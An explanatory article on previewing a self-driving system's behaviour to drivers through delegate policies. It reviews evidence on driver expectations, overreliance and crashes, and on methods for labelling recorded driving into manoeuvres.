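# Previewing an autopilot's behaviour before use: delegate policies that show drivers how a self-driving system will act

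## What a preview is and why drivers might want one

A preview of a self-driving system is any way of showing a driver how the system will act before the driver relies on it. In many cars, software now steers, brakes and changes lanes, while the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for what the car does. The manufacturer can replace that software over the air, so the driver may have to supervise behaviour that has changed since the day before. In 2021 a group at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign proposed a preview called AutoPreview, in which a copy of the driving software runs in the car and announces what the real software would do while the person does all the driving. The direct evidence for the idea comes from two short papers from that year.

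### An update overnight

Take an owner of a Tesla Model Y who subscribes to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the company's driver-assistance software. In November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 to a first wave of American customers. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new version upgrades "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Since the spring of 2026, according to Electrek, owners have been able to turn on automatic installation instead of approving each update by hand. New software then installs at 2 a.m. if the car is parked at home with more than 10 per cent charge. A car cannot return to an earlier version, according to *Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual. The release notes appear on the touchscreen once the installation is complete, and Tesla "strongly recommends" reading them.

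Some entries in the release notes predict the car's behaviour quite exactly. For example, the car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera, and pressing the accelerator cancels the slowdown. Other entries are much less useful to a driver. Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* points out that the company has not said how it defines a critical intervention or what it measured the 25 against. Phil Duan, one of Tesla's self-driving leads, wrote that an owner would struggle to feel the improvement on one trip, and that it emerges only across millions of miles. Even if he is right, an owner can't use an average over millions of miles to predict whether the car will pull out around a slow lorry, or how close it will get before it does. Sometimes a new build comes with unchanged notes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13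 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) relays a post saying this about a build from October.

### What the supervising driver needs to know

The owner's difficulty comes from how the car and driver share the work. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a scale of driving automation that regulators and manufacturers use, with six levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, which SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls "Partial Driving Automation", the system gives continuous help with both speed and steering, and the driver remains fully responsible. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's part as "You drive, you monitor." SAE Update (2022) is stricter, stating that the driver "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety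 requires it. FSD (Supervised) fits this description, since its driver has to watch the road at all times.

An SAE level describes the feature engaged at the moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. A driver who stops paying attention is still the driver. SAE gives the example of someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. At Level 3, by contrast, the system handles the whole driving task while the person stays available to take over on request. The car needs no human driver at Level 4, within limited service areas, or at Level 5, on all roads.

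Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to safety at this level is the human supervisor's ability to step in effectively when needed, which he calls "easier said than done". This is partly because drivers get distracted, and a preview doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone. Drivers also have to predict what the car will do. If an attentive driver expects the car to brake for a merging van and it doesn't, some of the time to act has passed before the driver notices.

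To say what such a driver would have to predict, it helps to have a few terms from robotics. A policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation from the car's sensors at time $t$ (such as a slower car ahead or a gap in the left lane), and $a_t$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ returns for it. The driving software in the owner's car is one such policy. An update replaces that policy with another, so the car may act differently on the same road in the same traffic.

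A self-driving system's actions can be described at two levels. A low-level action is a control signal, such as a steering angle of three degrees to the left or a certain pressure on the brake. A high-level action is a manoeuvre that a person would name, such as "change to the left lane" or "overtake". Driving software typically produces low-level actions, but people think in high-level ones, so a driver would learn very little from watching a stream of steering angles.

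A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system does, when it does it and where it fails. For example, a driver might believe, rightly or wrongly, that the car changes lanes once it gets within about three car lengths of the car in front. Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell (2021), in *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors*, say that before buying or switching on a new system, drivers should have a sense of which situations will lead it to issue a takeover request (a demand that the driver resume control), roughly when it will perform a given action, and in which situations it might fail. An expectation mismatch occurs when the system doesn't behave as the driver believes it will, as when the car hands back control on a bend that the driver thought it could manage.

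A driver's beliefs about the system matter because they determine how much the driver relies on it. Trust is calibrated when that reliance matches what the system can do. Someone who lets the car hold its lane on a dry motorway, but takes the wheel before roadworks where it tends to wander, trusts it about the right amount. Someone who lets it drive through the roadworks trusts it too much, and Shen and colleagues warn that a poor mental model raises this risk of over-reliance. Someone who switches it off even on the dry motorway trusts it too little. A preview that only makes drivers more willing to use the system therefore fails wherever they should be less willing.

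### AutoPreview and its three criteria

In *AutoPreview*, an extended abstract from CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues (2021) call the system whose behaviour the driver wants to learn the target autopilot. In the overnight case this would be version 15. Before the owner installs it, the manufacturer would supply a delegate policy, which copies the target's decisions and expresses them in human terms. The manufacturer would make it by imitation learning, training one policy to reproduce another's recorded decisions. The owner downloads the delegate and drives to work by hand. As the car comes up behind the lorry, the delegate receives the same kind of observation that the target would, and the owner sees a message that the new software would move to the left lane now. The car changes lanes only if the owner turns the wheel.

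The defining feature of the scheme is that nothing the delegate proposes reaches the steering, throttle or brakes. Shen and colleagues' diagram shows a more worrying example, in which the driver gets a message that the target autopilot, if it were running, would force them to take over at this moment. The driver is already holding the wheel, so they learn about the takeover request without having to respond to it. If the real autopilot were in charge, they would learn about it by having to grab the wheel.

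Shen and colleagues set three criteria for the design. The first is safety, meaning that people who are still learning how an autopilot behaves should not face danger because of their inexperience. The second is convenience, so the design should not require extra time for reading or study. The third is realism, meaning that people should learn through experience as close as possible to the real thing. For this criterion, they draw on social psychology research indicating that people form clearer and more accurate attitudes from realistic experience than from unrealistic experience.

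The criteria explain why the group rejected the two obvious alternatives. One is to learn by using the new software, perhaps with the car explaining its actions. This is realistic and takes no study, but it fails on safety. Real-time explanations respond to what is happening on the road, but they can't protect a driver from a surprise that comes before the driver understands the system. The method is also somewhat circular, because the owner needs to know how the software behaves to supervise it well, but learns this only by supervising it.

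The other alternative is to study the system offline. Researchers have built tools that pick out critical moments from recordings of a system's behaviour, and others that let users search the recordings for a given condition, such as hard braking. These tools are safe and answer specific questions, but Shen and colleagues object that exploring them takes effort. This goes against the "principle of least effort", the linguist George Zipf's idea that people tend to do whatever requires the least work. In their workshop paper, they wrote more bluntly that people are unlikely to spend enough time on such samples to form a sufficient mental model.

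Only the first half of the argument against live learning looks strong to me, and only when the driver is completely new to the system. An owner who has supervised version 14 for a year already has a good deal of relevant experience.

The case against offline study is the weaker of the two. It rests on a general principle about human laziness rather than a measurement, and no participants in the group's experiments studied offline, so the results can't show that a delegate does better. Using a delegate also takes some effort, since the driver has to attend to its messages in traffic. Shen and colleagues concede that this could add mental load and even raise the risk of an accident, which counts against their own first criterion.

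### The survey behind the proposal

When the group surveyed potential and existing users, 59.1 per cent said they rarely or never check release notes, and 77.3 per cent said they would prefer a previewing tool before purchase or deployment.

Shen and colleagues give no sample size. The shares who skip the notes (59.1 per cent) and want a preview (77.3 per cent) match 13 and 17 out of 22, so there may have been 22 respondents or a multiple of 22. No other total below 181 fits both figures. With 22 respondents, one changed answer would move either figure by about four and a half points. The usual 95 per cent intervals would run from about 39 to 77 per cent for skipping the notes and from about 57 to 90 per cent for wanting a preview. These intervals are calculated here from the inferred sample size, and they assume a random sample of drivers, which nothing in the paper establishes.

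Besides its size, the survey is limited by its mix of owners and people who might one day buy, since someone who has never owned such a car has had few release notes to read. Respondents could also express interest in a tool that doesn't exist yet without having to use it. The survey makes it plausible that release notes leave many drivers uninformed and that a preview would interest them, but it doesn't show whether they would keep one running for a week of commuting.

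### Live explanations and shadow mode

One existing technology that closely resembles AutoPreview is the explanation a car gives while it is driving itself. Version 15 of Tesla's FSD, for example, added Reality View, a generated video of the car's surroundings as if from a camera above the roof. According to Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, arrows in the video show FSD's planned turns and pins show its planned parking spot. This may help a driver who is supervising the system, because it gives some warning of the next manoeuvre. But a driver who learns the software's behaviour this way has already handed it the controls. Showing the same arrows while the owner was still steering, before the new version controlled the car, would be close to what Shen and colleagues propose.

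The second is "shadow mode", in which a developer silently runs driving software in customers' cars. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls" and provide data on how they would perform in real conditions. Pauly's *Shadow mode as the next step towards driverless cars* explains that the developer compares the software's hypothetical driving decisions with what the human driver did, partly to discover unusual situations that nobody had thought of and partly to evaluate safety. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) reported that Tesla was already collecting data from 425,000 customer-owned vehicles, and that its system kept learning in shadow mode when Autopilot was off.

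Shadow mode and a delegate both take in the real road and work out an action without touching the controls, but they differ in who receives the result. In shadow mode it goes to the developer, who wants to know where the software is wrong. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists the sort of event that a developer would select for this purpose, such as software that detects an obstacle ahead and makes no attempt to avoid it. The owner of the car would surely like to know about that too. A delegate shows it to the owner at once, in words or symbols that name the manoeuvre, and the owner can consider it when deciding whether to install the update.

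## How wrong expectations lead to distrust and crashes

A driver's wrong beliefs about a Level 2 system can cause harm in three ways. A driver who expects the car to brake for a stopped lorry may wait for it to brake and react too late. One who is surprised when the car slows sharply on an empty road may lose confidence in the system and switch it off, even if the slowdown was harmless. And one who thinks the car is steering, when it is only holding its speed, may let it drift off the road. The evidence is strongest for late reactions, because researchers have staged such emergencies on a test track.

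### Waiting for the car to act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. For a sample of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 39 per cent.

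In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed, moment by moment, what each of the same 76 drivers did. The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h on a track near Gothenburg. The team used a "Wizard-of-Oz" method, in which a person plays the part of the machine, and a safety driver sat in the back seat. Coming over a crest, the drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it until about three seconds, or 60 metres, before impact. The Volvo didn't brake or give any warning.

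Pipkorn and colleagues used video to note when each driver first showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers had also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. Four drivers gave middling ratings. The others compare as follows, with median times in seconds before the car reached the object.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
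|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 | 7.34 |
| Hands on the wheel, for drivers who had them off | 1.23 | 2.40 |
| Start of steering | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| Number who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups noticed that something was wrong at about the same time, but the drivers with high trust did less in response. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds that separated the two groups' steering. About a third of the drivers who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. After the drive, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to act.

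Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the delay. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches, and a driver who is in control brakes or steers once it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake waits longer before reacting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others, in which adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than drivers who had only ordinary cruise control and never expected the car to slow down by itself.

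The split between high and low trust is somewhat suspect, though, because the drivers rated their trust after the encounter. Drivers who had just hit a dummy car had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the automation, and those who swerved in time had a reason to say they hadn't. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 25 still avoided the object, and they steered only slightly later than the low-trust group. Much of the difference between the medians therefore comes from the drivers who crashed.

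Inattention is the main rival explanation, and it may account for some of the crashes. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, studied 54 of the drivers over the whole drive and found three patterns associated with crashing: looking less at the road ahead, keeping their gaze more concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly when the car reminded them to pay attention. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed showed the first pattern.

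But all but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so a driver who crashed after daydreaming a minute earlier still saw the object. Inattention and a wrong expectation probably also reinforce each other, since a driver who believes the car can cope has less reason to watch the road. The experiments can't show which came first.

The time drivers need to put their hands back on the wheel doesn't explain the crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take them off. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel also didn't steer significantly earlier. This is a problem for any carmaker that relies on a steering-wheel sensor to check that the driver is supervising.

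### Drivers trained to expect too much or too little

All 76 Volvo drivers received instructions on the system's limits, so comparing them can't show how much the instructions mattered. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested this more directly at Virginia Tech in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They gave 96 drivers different descriptions of a car, some of which were wrong.

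The car was an Infiniti Q50 whose steering assistance the team could make better or worse. It stayed in the centre of the lane and took most curves without help at the better setting, but wandered between the lane markings and couldn't take curves alone at the worse one. In a video and a talk beside the car, the team told some drivers that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances" and others that they would "likely need to intervene". The description matched the car for half of the drivers and was wrong for the other half.

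Everyone then drove for about 45 minutes on public roads before moving to a test track. There they drove at 40 mph, at times texting or watching a video and at times doing neither. The team staged one of two emergencies on the seventh of 12 runs. Either the car veered towards the edge of the road, or the vehicle ahead pulled aside to reveal another braking hard from 40 to 20 mph.

On public roads, drivers who had heard the favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whichever version of the car they had. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.0 to 9.3, so the effect could be tiny or very large. Russell and colleagues found a similar difference in hand position in the seconds before the emergency, but neither the description nor the quality of the steering significantly affected how long it took to resolve the emergency. The hands-on-wheel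 rule in the Volvo experiments also made no detectable difference to drivers' responses.

This result is only weak evidence against Victor and colleagues, because the descriptions differed only in their claims about steering, while half of the drivers faced an emergency that called for braking. By then the drivers had also spent most of an hour watching what the car could actually do, so some may have stopped believing the description they had heard. In the braking emergency, the adaptive cruise control could slow the car. Several drivers told the researchers that they saw the slower vehicle but held off braking because they wanted to "see what the car would do". Their trust in the car was justified, but waiting in the same way in front of the Volvo team's obstacle would have led to a collision.

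Accurate expectations may not always make driving safer. On the test track, drivers of the better version looked away from the road more, by 6.4 percentage points, if they had heard the favourable description. Their beliefs about the car were correct, and they used them as a reason to look at the phone. A preview that accurately shows a competent system could have the same effect.

### Hazards that a driver could have seen

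Crash investigators see many more cases than a test track can produce, but they know much less about each driver. Between 2021 and 2024, NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, April 2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. The agency set aside about half of them, for example because there was too little evidence or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

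For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least ten. Drivers in the Volvo experiments had about three seconds after the car in front moved aside, and most avoided the obstacle. In the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had records of the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers hadn't braked until the last second before impact, if at all, and 78 per cent hadn't steered until then, if at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

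A log that shows no braking doesn't show why the driver didn't brake. A driver reading a text message and a driver watching the trailer, waiting for the car to slow down, leave much the same record. NHTSA mostly points to inattention. It found that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, even though they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time. But NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, also describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency blamed the design for encouraging too much confidence and thought the name "Autopilot" could do so as well. Neither document reports interviews in which the drivers said what they had expected, so the gap is an inference from the design and the crashes.

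NHTSA's figures don't show how many drivers in the 211 crashes were watching the road and so might have benefited from a preview. The figures also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police involve an airbag. The analysis also leaves out every time a driver saw the hazard and braked. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, and NHTSA then opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

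### The investigations of 2026

Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways while they watch the road, had the same mixture of causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported on both in March 2026. Skores (2026) describes them in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. A Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the stopped car's driver. Eight days later, a Mach-E in Philadelphia hit two stationary vehicles and killed both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or tried to steer away.

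The NTSB named overreliance on the automation as a contributing factor in both crashes. It also found that the San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver was intoxicated, speeding and using a phone. Better knowledge of BlueCruise might have persuaded the San Antonio driver to watch the road more, but it seems unlikely that it would have made much difference to the Philadelphia driver. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, but the NTSB did find that the driver-monitoring systems had failed to detect glances away from the road.

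A driver could easily misjudge how BlueCruise responds to a stopped car. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that its adaptive cruise control stops responding to stationary objects when the car is travelling above 62 mph. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, may still react, though not always in time. A driver who has watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic sees no sign of the cruise control's limit until a stationary vehicle appears.

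Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), raises a different problem, because drivers may rely on it to warn them when its cameras' view is impaired. In March 2026 NHTSA moved its inquiry into FSD from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents to examine. FSD depends entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare or airborne dust degrades their view. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

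NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July while the investigation was still open, raises the possibility that the drivers didn't know that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. If so, they may have had a fair idea of what the cameras could do in good weather. Their mistake would have been to assume that FSD was working properly because it gave no warning.

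Tesla began work on an update to this software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had sent out the update or which vehicles had received it. Owners are unlikely to know either, which makes it hard for them to tell whether their car will still behave in low sun as it did last winter.

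### Harmless surprises and lost trust

Distrust usually begins with events much less serious than a crash. From late 2021, many Tesla owners complained of "phantom braking", in which the car slowed suddenly with nothing in front of it. They typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. For a driver who has no idea what triggered it, the braking is a clear mismatch between what the car does and what the driver expects.

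There is little evidence that such surprises also cause accidents, for instance when the car behind fails to stop. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, after removing duplicates, and no collisions. The agency closed the inquiry in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, but added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Still, if this kind of sudden braking often led to crashes, so many reports should have included at least a few.

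The effect on trust is harder to judge from the same document. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software in early 2022 to address the problem, which may account for much of the decline. Complaints had also bunched around recalls and news stories, so part of the decline may reflect fading publicity. Some owners may have got used to the braking. Others may have stopped using cruise control and so had nothing more to report, but NHTSA doesn't say how many stopped using it.

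A simulator study by Lees and Lee (2007), summarised by Russell and colleagues, compared collision-warning systems that gave unnecessary alarms. Some alarms responded to a real event on the road that turned out to be harmless, and others had no visible cause. Drivers trusted a system with many alarms of the first kind as much as one that gave only true alerts, but alarms with no visible cause reduced their trust. Phantom braking seems to belong with the second kind, because drivers reported seeing no vehicle ahead that could have triggered it. If drivers could connect the braking with shadows on the road, they might lose less trust, although an alarm is milder than a car braking by itself.

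The description drivers read before using a system can also affect their trust in it. In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), also summarised by Russell and colleagues, three groups read different descriptions of an adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, another left out the system's failures, and the third warned of problems that would never occur. With experience, the groups' mental models moved closer to how the system really worked. But drivers who had started with incorrect information needed more mental effort to correct their understanding, and they still ended up with lower trust and acceptance than those who had read the correct description.

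In Russell and colleagues' study, however, drivers' ratings of trust in the steering assistance didn't fall significantly after a staged emergency, and they rose by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale over the whole session. But the drivers' behaviour changed in ways a questionnaire alone would have missed. After the emergency, they were less likely to take their hands off the wheel for most of a run. They also looked away from the road less, by eight percentage points when they had a video to watch, even though the team had told them to expect no more planned surprises. The study couldn't show whether any driver would have stopped using the system, because an experimenter in the car decided when to switch it on.

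Lower trust isn't always harmful, either. In another experiment that Russell and colleagues describe, Bliss and Acton (2003) told drivers how reliable a collision alarm was. Drivers whose alarm was right half the time responded to it less often than drivers whose alarm was always right, but they had fewer collisions and checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving.

Carmakers also have to weigh one kind of surprise against another. According to Jacobs, BlueCruise ignores stationary objects when the car is travelling above 62 mph, to avoid phantom braking for bridges and roadside signs. This spares drivers many small shocks that make people switch a system off, but it also means a driver may wait for the car to brake for a stopped vehicle when it isn't going to. A carmaker that tuned the system only to keep its users' trust would be tempted to accept that risk too readily.

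### Being wrong about which function is on

A driver can understand each of a car's functions and still be wrong about which ones are working. Of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed, 111 seem to have happened this way. With Autopilot on, the cruise control manages the car's speed and Autosteer keeps it in its lane. If the driver turns the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switches off, but the cruise control stays on and the car keeps its speed. A driver who turned the wheel without meaning to take over may not realise that nobody is steering.

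Drivers have very little time to find out. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds before the crash. Usually the car ran off the road. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested were more forgiving. They paused lane-centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards.

NHTSA named drivers' disengagement, together with the design of the system, as the key contributor to these crashes. A driver watching the lane would probably have noticed the drift and corrected it, whatever they believed about Autosteer. The wrong belief explains why a driver might have thought it safe not to watch.

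Ford found similar confusion while it was developing BlueCruise. Jacobs reports that in an early trial with General Motors' Super Cruise, 80 per cent of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford's own tests in 2019, more than half of participants either pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct a drift out of the lane. Jacobs gives no sample sizes, so it's unclear how reliable these percentages are.

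Ford redesigned the displays and reworded its alerts before launching BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* quotes driver statements and crash reports as evidence that some people still find the system confusing. Ford replied that customer feedback and its own research since the launch showed no sign of such confusion.

A better display doesn't always clear up the confusion. In a simulator study by Banks and Stanton (2016), also summarised by Russell and colleagues, drivers checked the display to find out whether they or the car were driving, but it confused them. Nearly a quarter failed to regain control when the system prompted them to. A preview can teach drivers that turning the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on, though they would still have to notice when this happens.

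### Knowing a limit and expecting it

The 76 drivers in the Volvo experiments had been warned about the kind of hazard they would meet. Sixteen had read instructions, and the other 60 had gone through detailed classroom training. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the team stressed the system's limits, told the drivers to supervise it continuously, and gave examples of things they would have to deal with themselves, including potholes and objects in the lane. Even so, 21 of the drivers hit an object in the lane.

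The training may have helped some of the 55 who avoided it, but the experiments can't show how many because all 76 received instructions. The drivers who crashed, though, had also seen the car handle the road without trouble for half an hour, which gave them a reason to trust it despite the instructions. People find this kind of experience persuasive and generalise too far from it. In a simulator study by Itoh (2012), summarised by Russell and colleagues, some drivers came to expect adaptive cruise control to brake for an already stationary vehicle, which it couldn't do. Itoh thought they had picked up the idea by repeatedly watching it slow down behind vehicles that were coming to a stop.

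Victor and colleagues conclude that watching the threat with hands on the wheel is not enough if the driver doesn't understand the need to act. They recommend that carmakers either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make sure drivers "unmistakably" understand their part in it. Drivers can be told about a limit in a release note, a tutorial or a legally required notice, as they were in the Volvo classroom. But to expect that limit on the road, they have to recognise the situation as it develops and predict, within a second or two, that the car will do nothing.

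A delegate policy could in principle give drivers practice at this. A driver steering round a stopped car would see from the display that the target autopilot would have carried straight on. This would work only if the driver met a stopped car during the preview and the delegate copied the target's mistake. On an uneventful commute, half an hour of sensible announcements might leave the driver with the same expectations as half an hour in the Volvo.

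## Building the delegate policy

Shen and colleagues propose that the company build the delegate policy in three steps: record the target autopilot's observations and control signals, group the control signals into named manoeuvres, and train a model to predict the manoeuvre from the observation. Grouping is the hardest step, and any mistake in it carries over into the delegate's predictions.

### Recording the target autopilot

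Shen and colleagues treat the target as a black box, assuming nothing about its internal structure. The company uses only the observations that go in and the low-level actions that come out, even though it wrote the software and could look inside. The same procedure therefore works for a planner made of hand-written rules and for a neural network, whose millions of numerical settings mean very little to a human reader.

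But the assumption also discards useful information. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu et al., 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, distinguishes policies that output control signals from those that output waypoints, the points the car plans to pass through. A list of waypoints that crosses into the left lane already describes a lane change. A steering angle of three degrees to the left could begin a lane change, follow a gentle bend or avoid a pothole, and the company has to see what the car does next to know which.

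It therefore matters who is driving during the recording. If the target is in control, the next few seconds show the whole manoeuvre. If a person is driving while the target runs in the background, as in shadow mode, the target may output a command to steer left to pass a lorry, but the car stays where the person keeps it. The target's next output responds to that unchanged position, so the recording repeatedly captures the start of a lane change and never a complete one. To use such recordings, a company would have to play the manoeuvre out in a simulator or read the target's planned waypoints, which a strict black box doesn't provide.

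### Dividing a drive into manoeuvres

Shen and colleagues cite two general methods for dividing recorded behaviour into parts, CompILE and TACO. Their developers tested both on simple simulated tasks rather than on driving.

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to cut a recording into segments and give each segment a code. A second network then has to reproduce the original actions from these codes. Sensible cuts make the actions easier to reproduce, so the first network can learn to find them without labelled data. In one test, a simulated robot arm touched coloured targets one after another. CompILE recovered the exact boundaries 62.0 per cent of the time with three targets and 41.7 per cent with five, even though the team gave it the number of segments.

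The codes are a bigger problem for a delegate because they don't come with names. In another test, an agent had to visit or pick up certain types of object, but Kipf and colleagues found that the network's codes mostly reflected where the agent went. On driving data, the network might split lane changes by the car's speed, or use one code for both slowing on a slip road and slowing behind a lorry. Somebody would have to watch examples of each code and decide what to call it. Accuracy with three targets rose to 99.5 per cent when the team supplied the correct codes during training, which means much of the difficulty disappears once people have chosen the categories.

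*TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) starts from categories that people have chosen. A person writes a "sketch", which lists the sub-tasks of a recording in order but not when each one begins. The sketch of a short drive might be "keep lane, change left, keep lane, change right". TACO then trains a separate policy for each sub-task while it works out where the boundaries lie. A boundary is plausible if the "change left" policy reproduces the steering after it better than the "keep lane" policy does. In four simulated tests, two of them with a robot arm that dialled numbers on a keypad, TACO correctly labelled 95.3 to 99.8 per cent of time steps. In one of these tests, two versions of a method that placed the boundaries first and trained the policies afterwards correctly labelled only 41 and 57 per cent.

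A carmaker with millions of miles of recordings could hardly pay people to write a sketch of every drive. Driving researchers in 2025 and 2026 instead fixed a list of manoeuvres in advance and wrote rules that recognise them in the car's path. In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model that first chooses a manoeuvre and then plans a path to match. To train it, they labelled stretches of expert driving automatically. These are their rules for speed, with thresholds estimated from the training data.

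| Label | Rule for the stretch of driving |
|---|---|
| Stop | Speed stays at or below 1.333 m/s, and the car covers less than about 2 m |
| Decelerate | Speed falls by at least 0.448 m/s each second, on trend |
| Keep | Speed changes by less than the limits for "decelerate" and "accelerate" |
| Accelerate | Speed rises by at least 0.429 m/s each second, on trend |

Sideways movement is harder to label. Zheng and colleagues' rules can identify a nearly straight path, in which the car's heading changes by no more than 15 degrees and it moves less than 1.5 metres to the side. But a path that bends left could be a left turn, a left lane change or the car following a curved lane. For these cases, the rules produce a short list of possible labels, and a further step uses the camera images to choose between them.

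Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, ran into the same limit when they combined seven public datasets into a collection of 86,624 labelled segments. They matched the car's path to the lanes where they had detailed maps, but didn't label lane changes where they had only the car's position and heading over time, because such data can't show whether the car has moved into another lane. A company that followed Shen and colleagues' description exactly, recording only steering, brake and pedal signals, would have even less information. It probably couldn't reliably label lane changes, which are the only manoeuvres that the AutoPreview prototype announced.

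Even with lane data, rules can often misidentify lane changes. In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) wrote rules to find six kinds of event in recordings from 465 drivers, and human reviewers checked the results against video. For five kinds, including acceleration and turns at intersections, the reviewers confirmed between 94.8 and 99.6 per cent of a sample. For lane changes, they watched all 36,488 candidates that had usable video and confirmed only 61.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues blame the uneven quality of lane signals and road geometry across 115 car models. A carmaker that labels recordings from its own cars should do better but would still need people to check the labels.

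*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) combined rules and human review in this way for 16,446 clips. Rules based on steering, speed and turn signals gave each clip a provisional manoeuvre label, and reviewers then watched the 20-second video. They didn't accept a turn signal alone as evidence of a lane change, and they put uncertain clips in a separate "atypical" group.

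A delegate also needs to learn when a manoeuvre starts, and the labels are often imprecise about this. Bao and colleagues found that their sources could differ by several seconds on when an action began or ended. They therefore trained only on the middle of each manoeuvre, which for a lane change ran from 1.5 seconds before the car crossed the line to one second after. This is reasonable for recognising the type of manoeuvre in a video, but it discards the beginning, which a delegate needs in order to show a driver when the new software would pull out.

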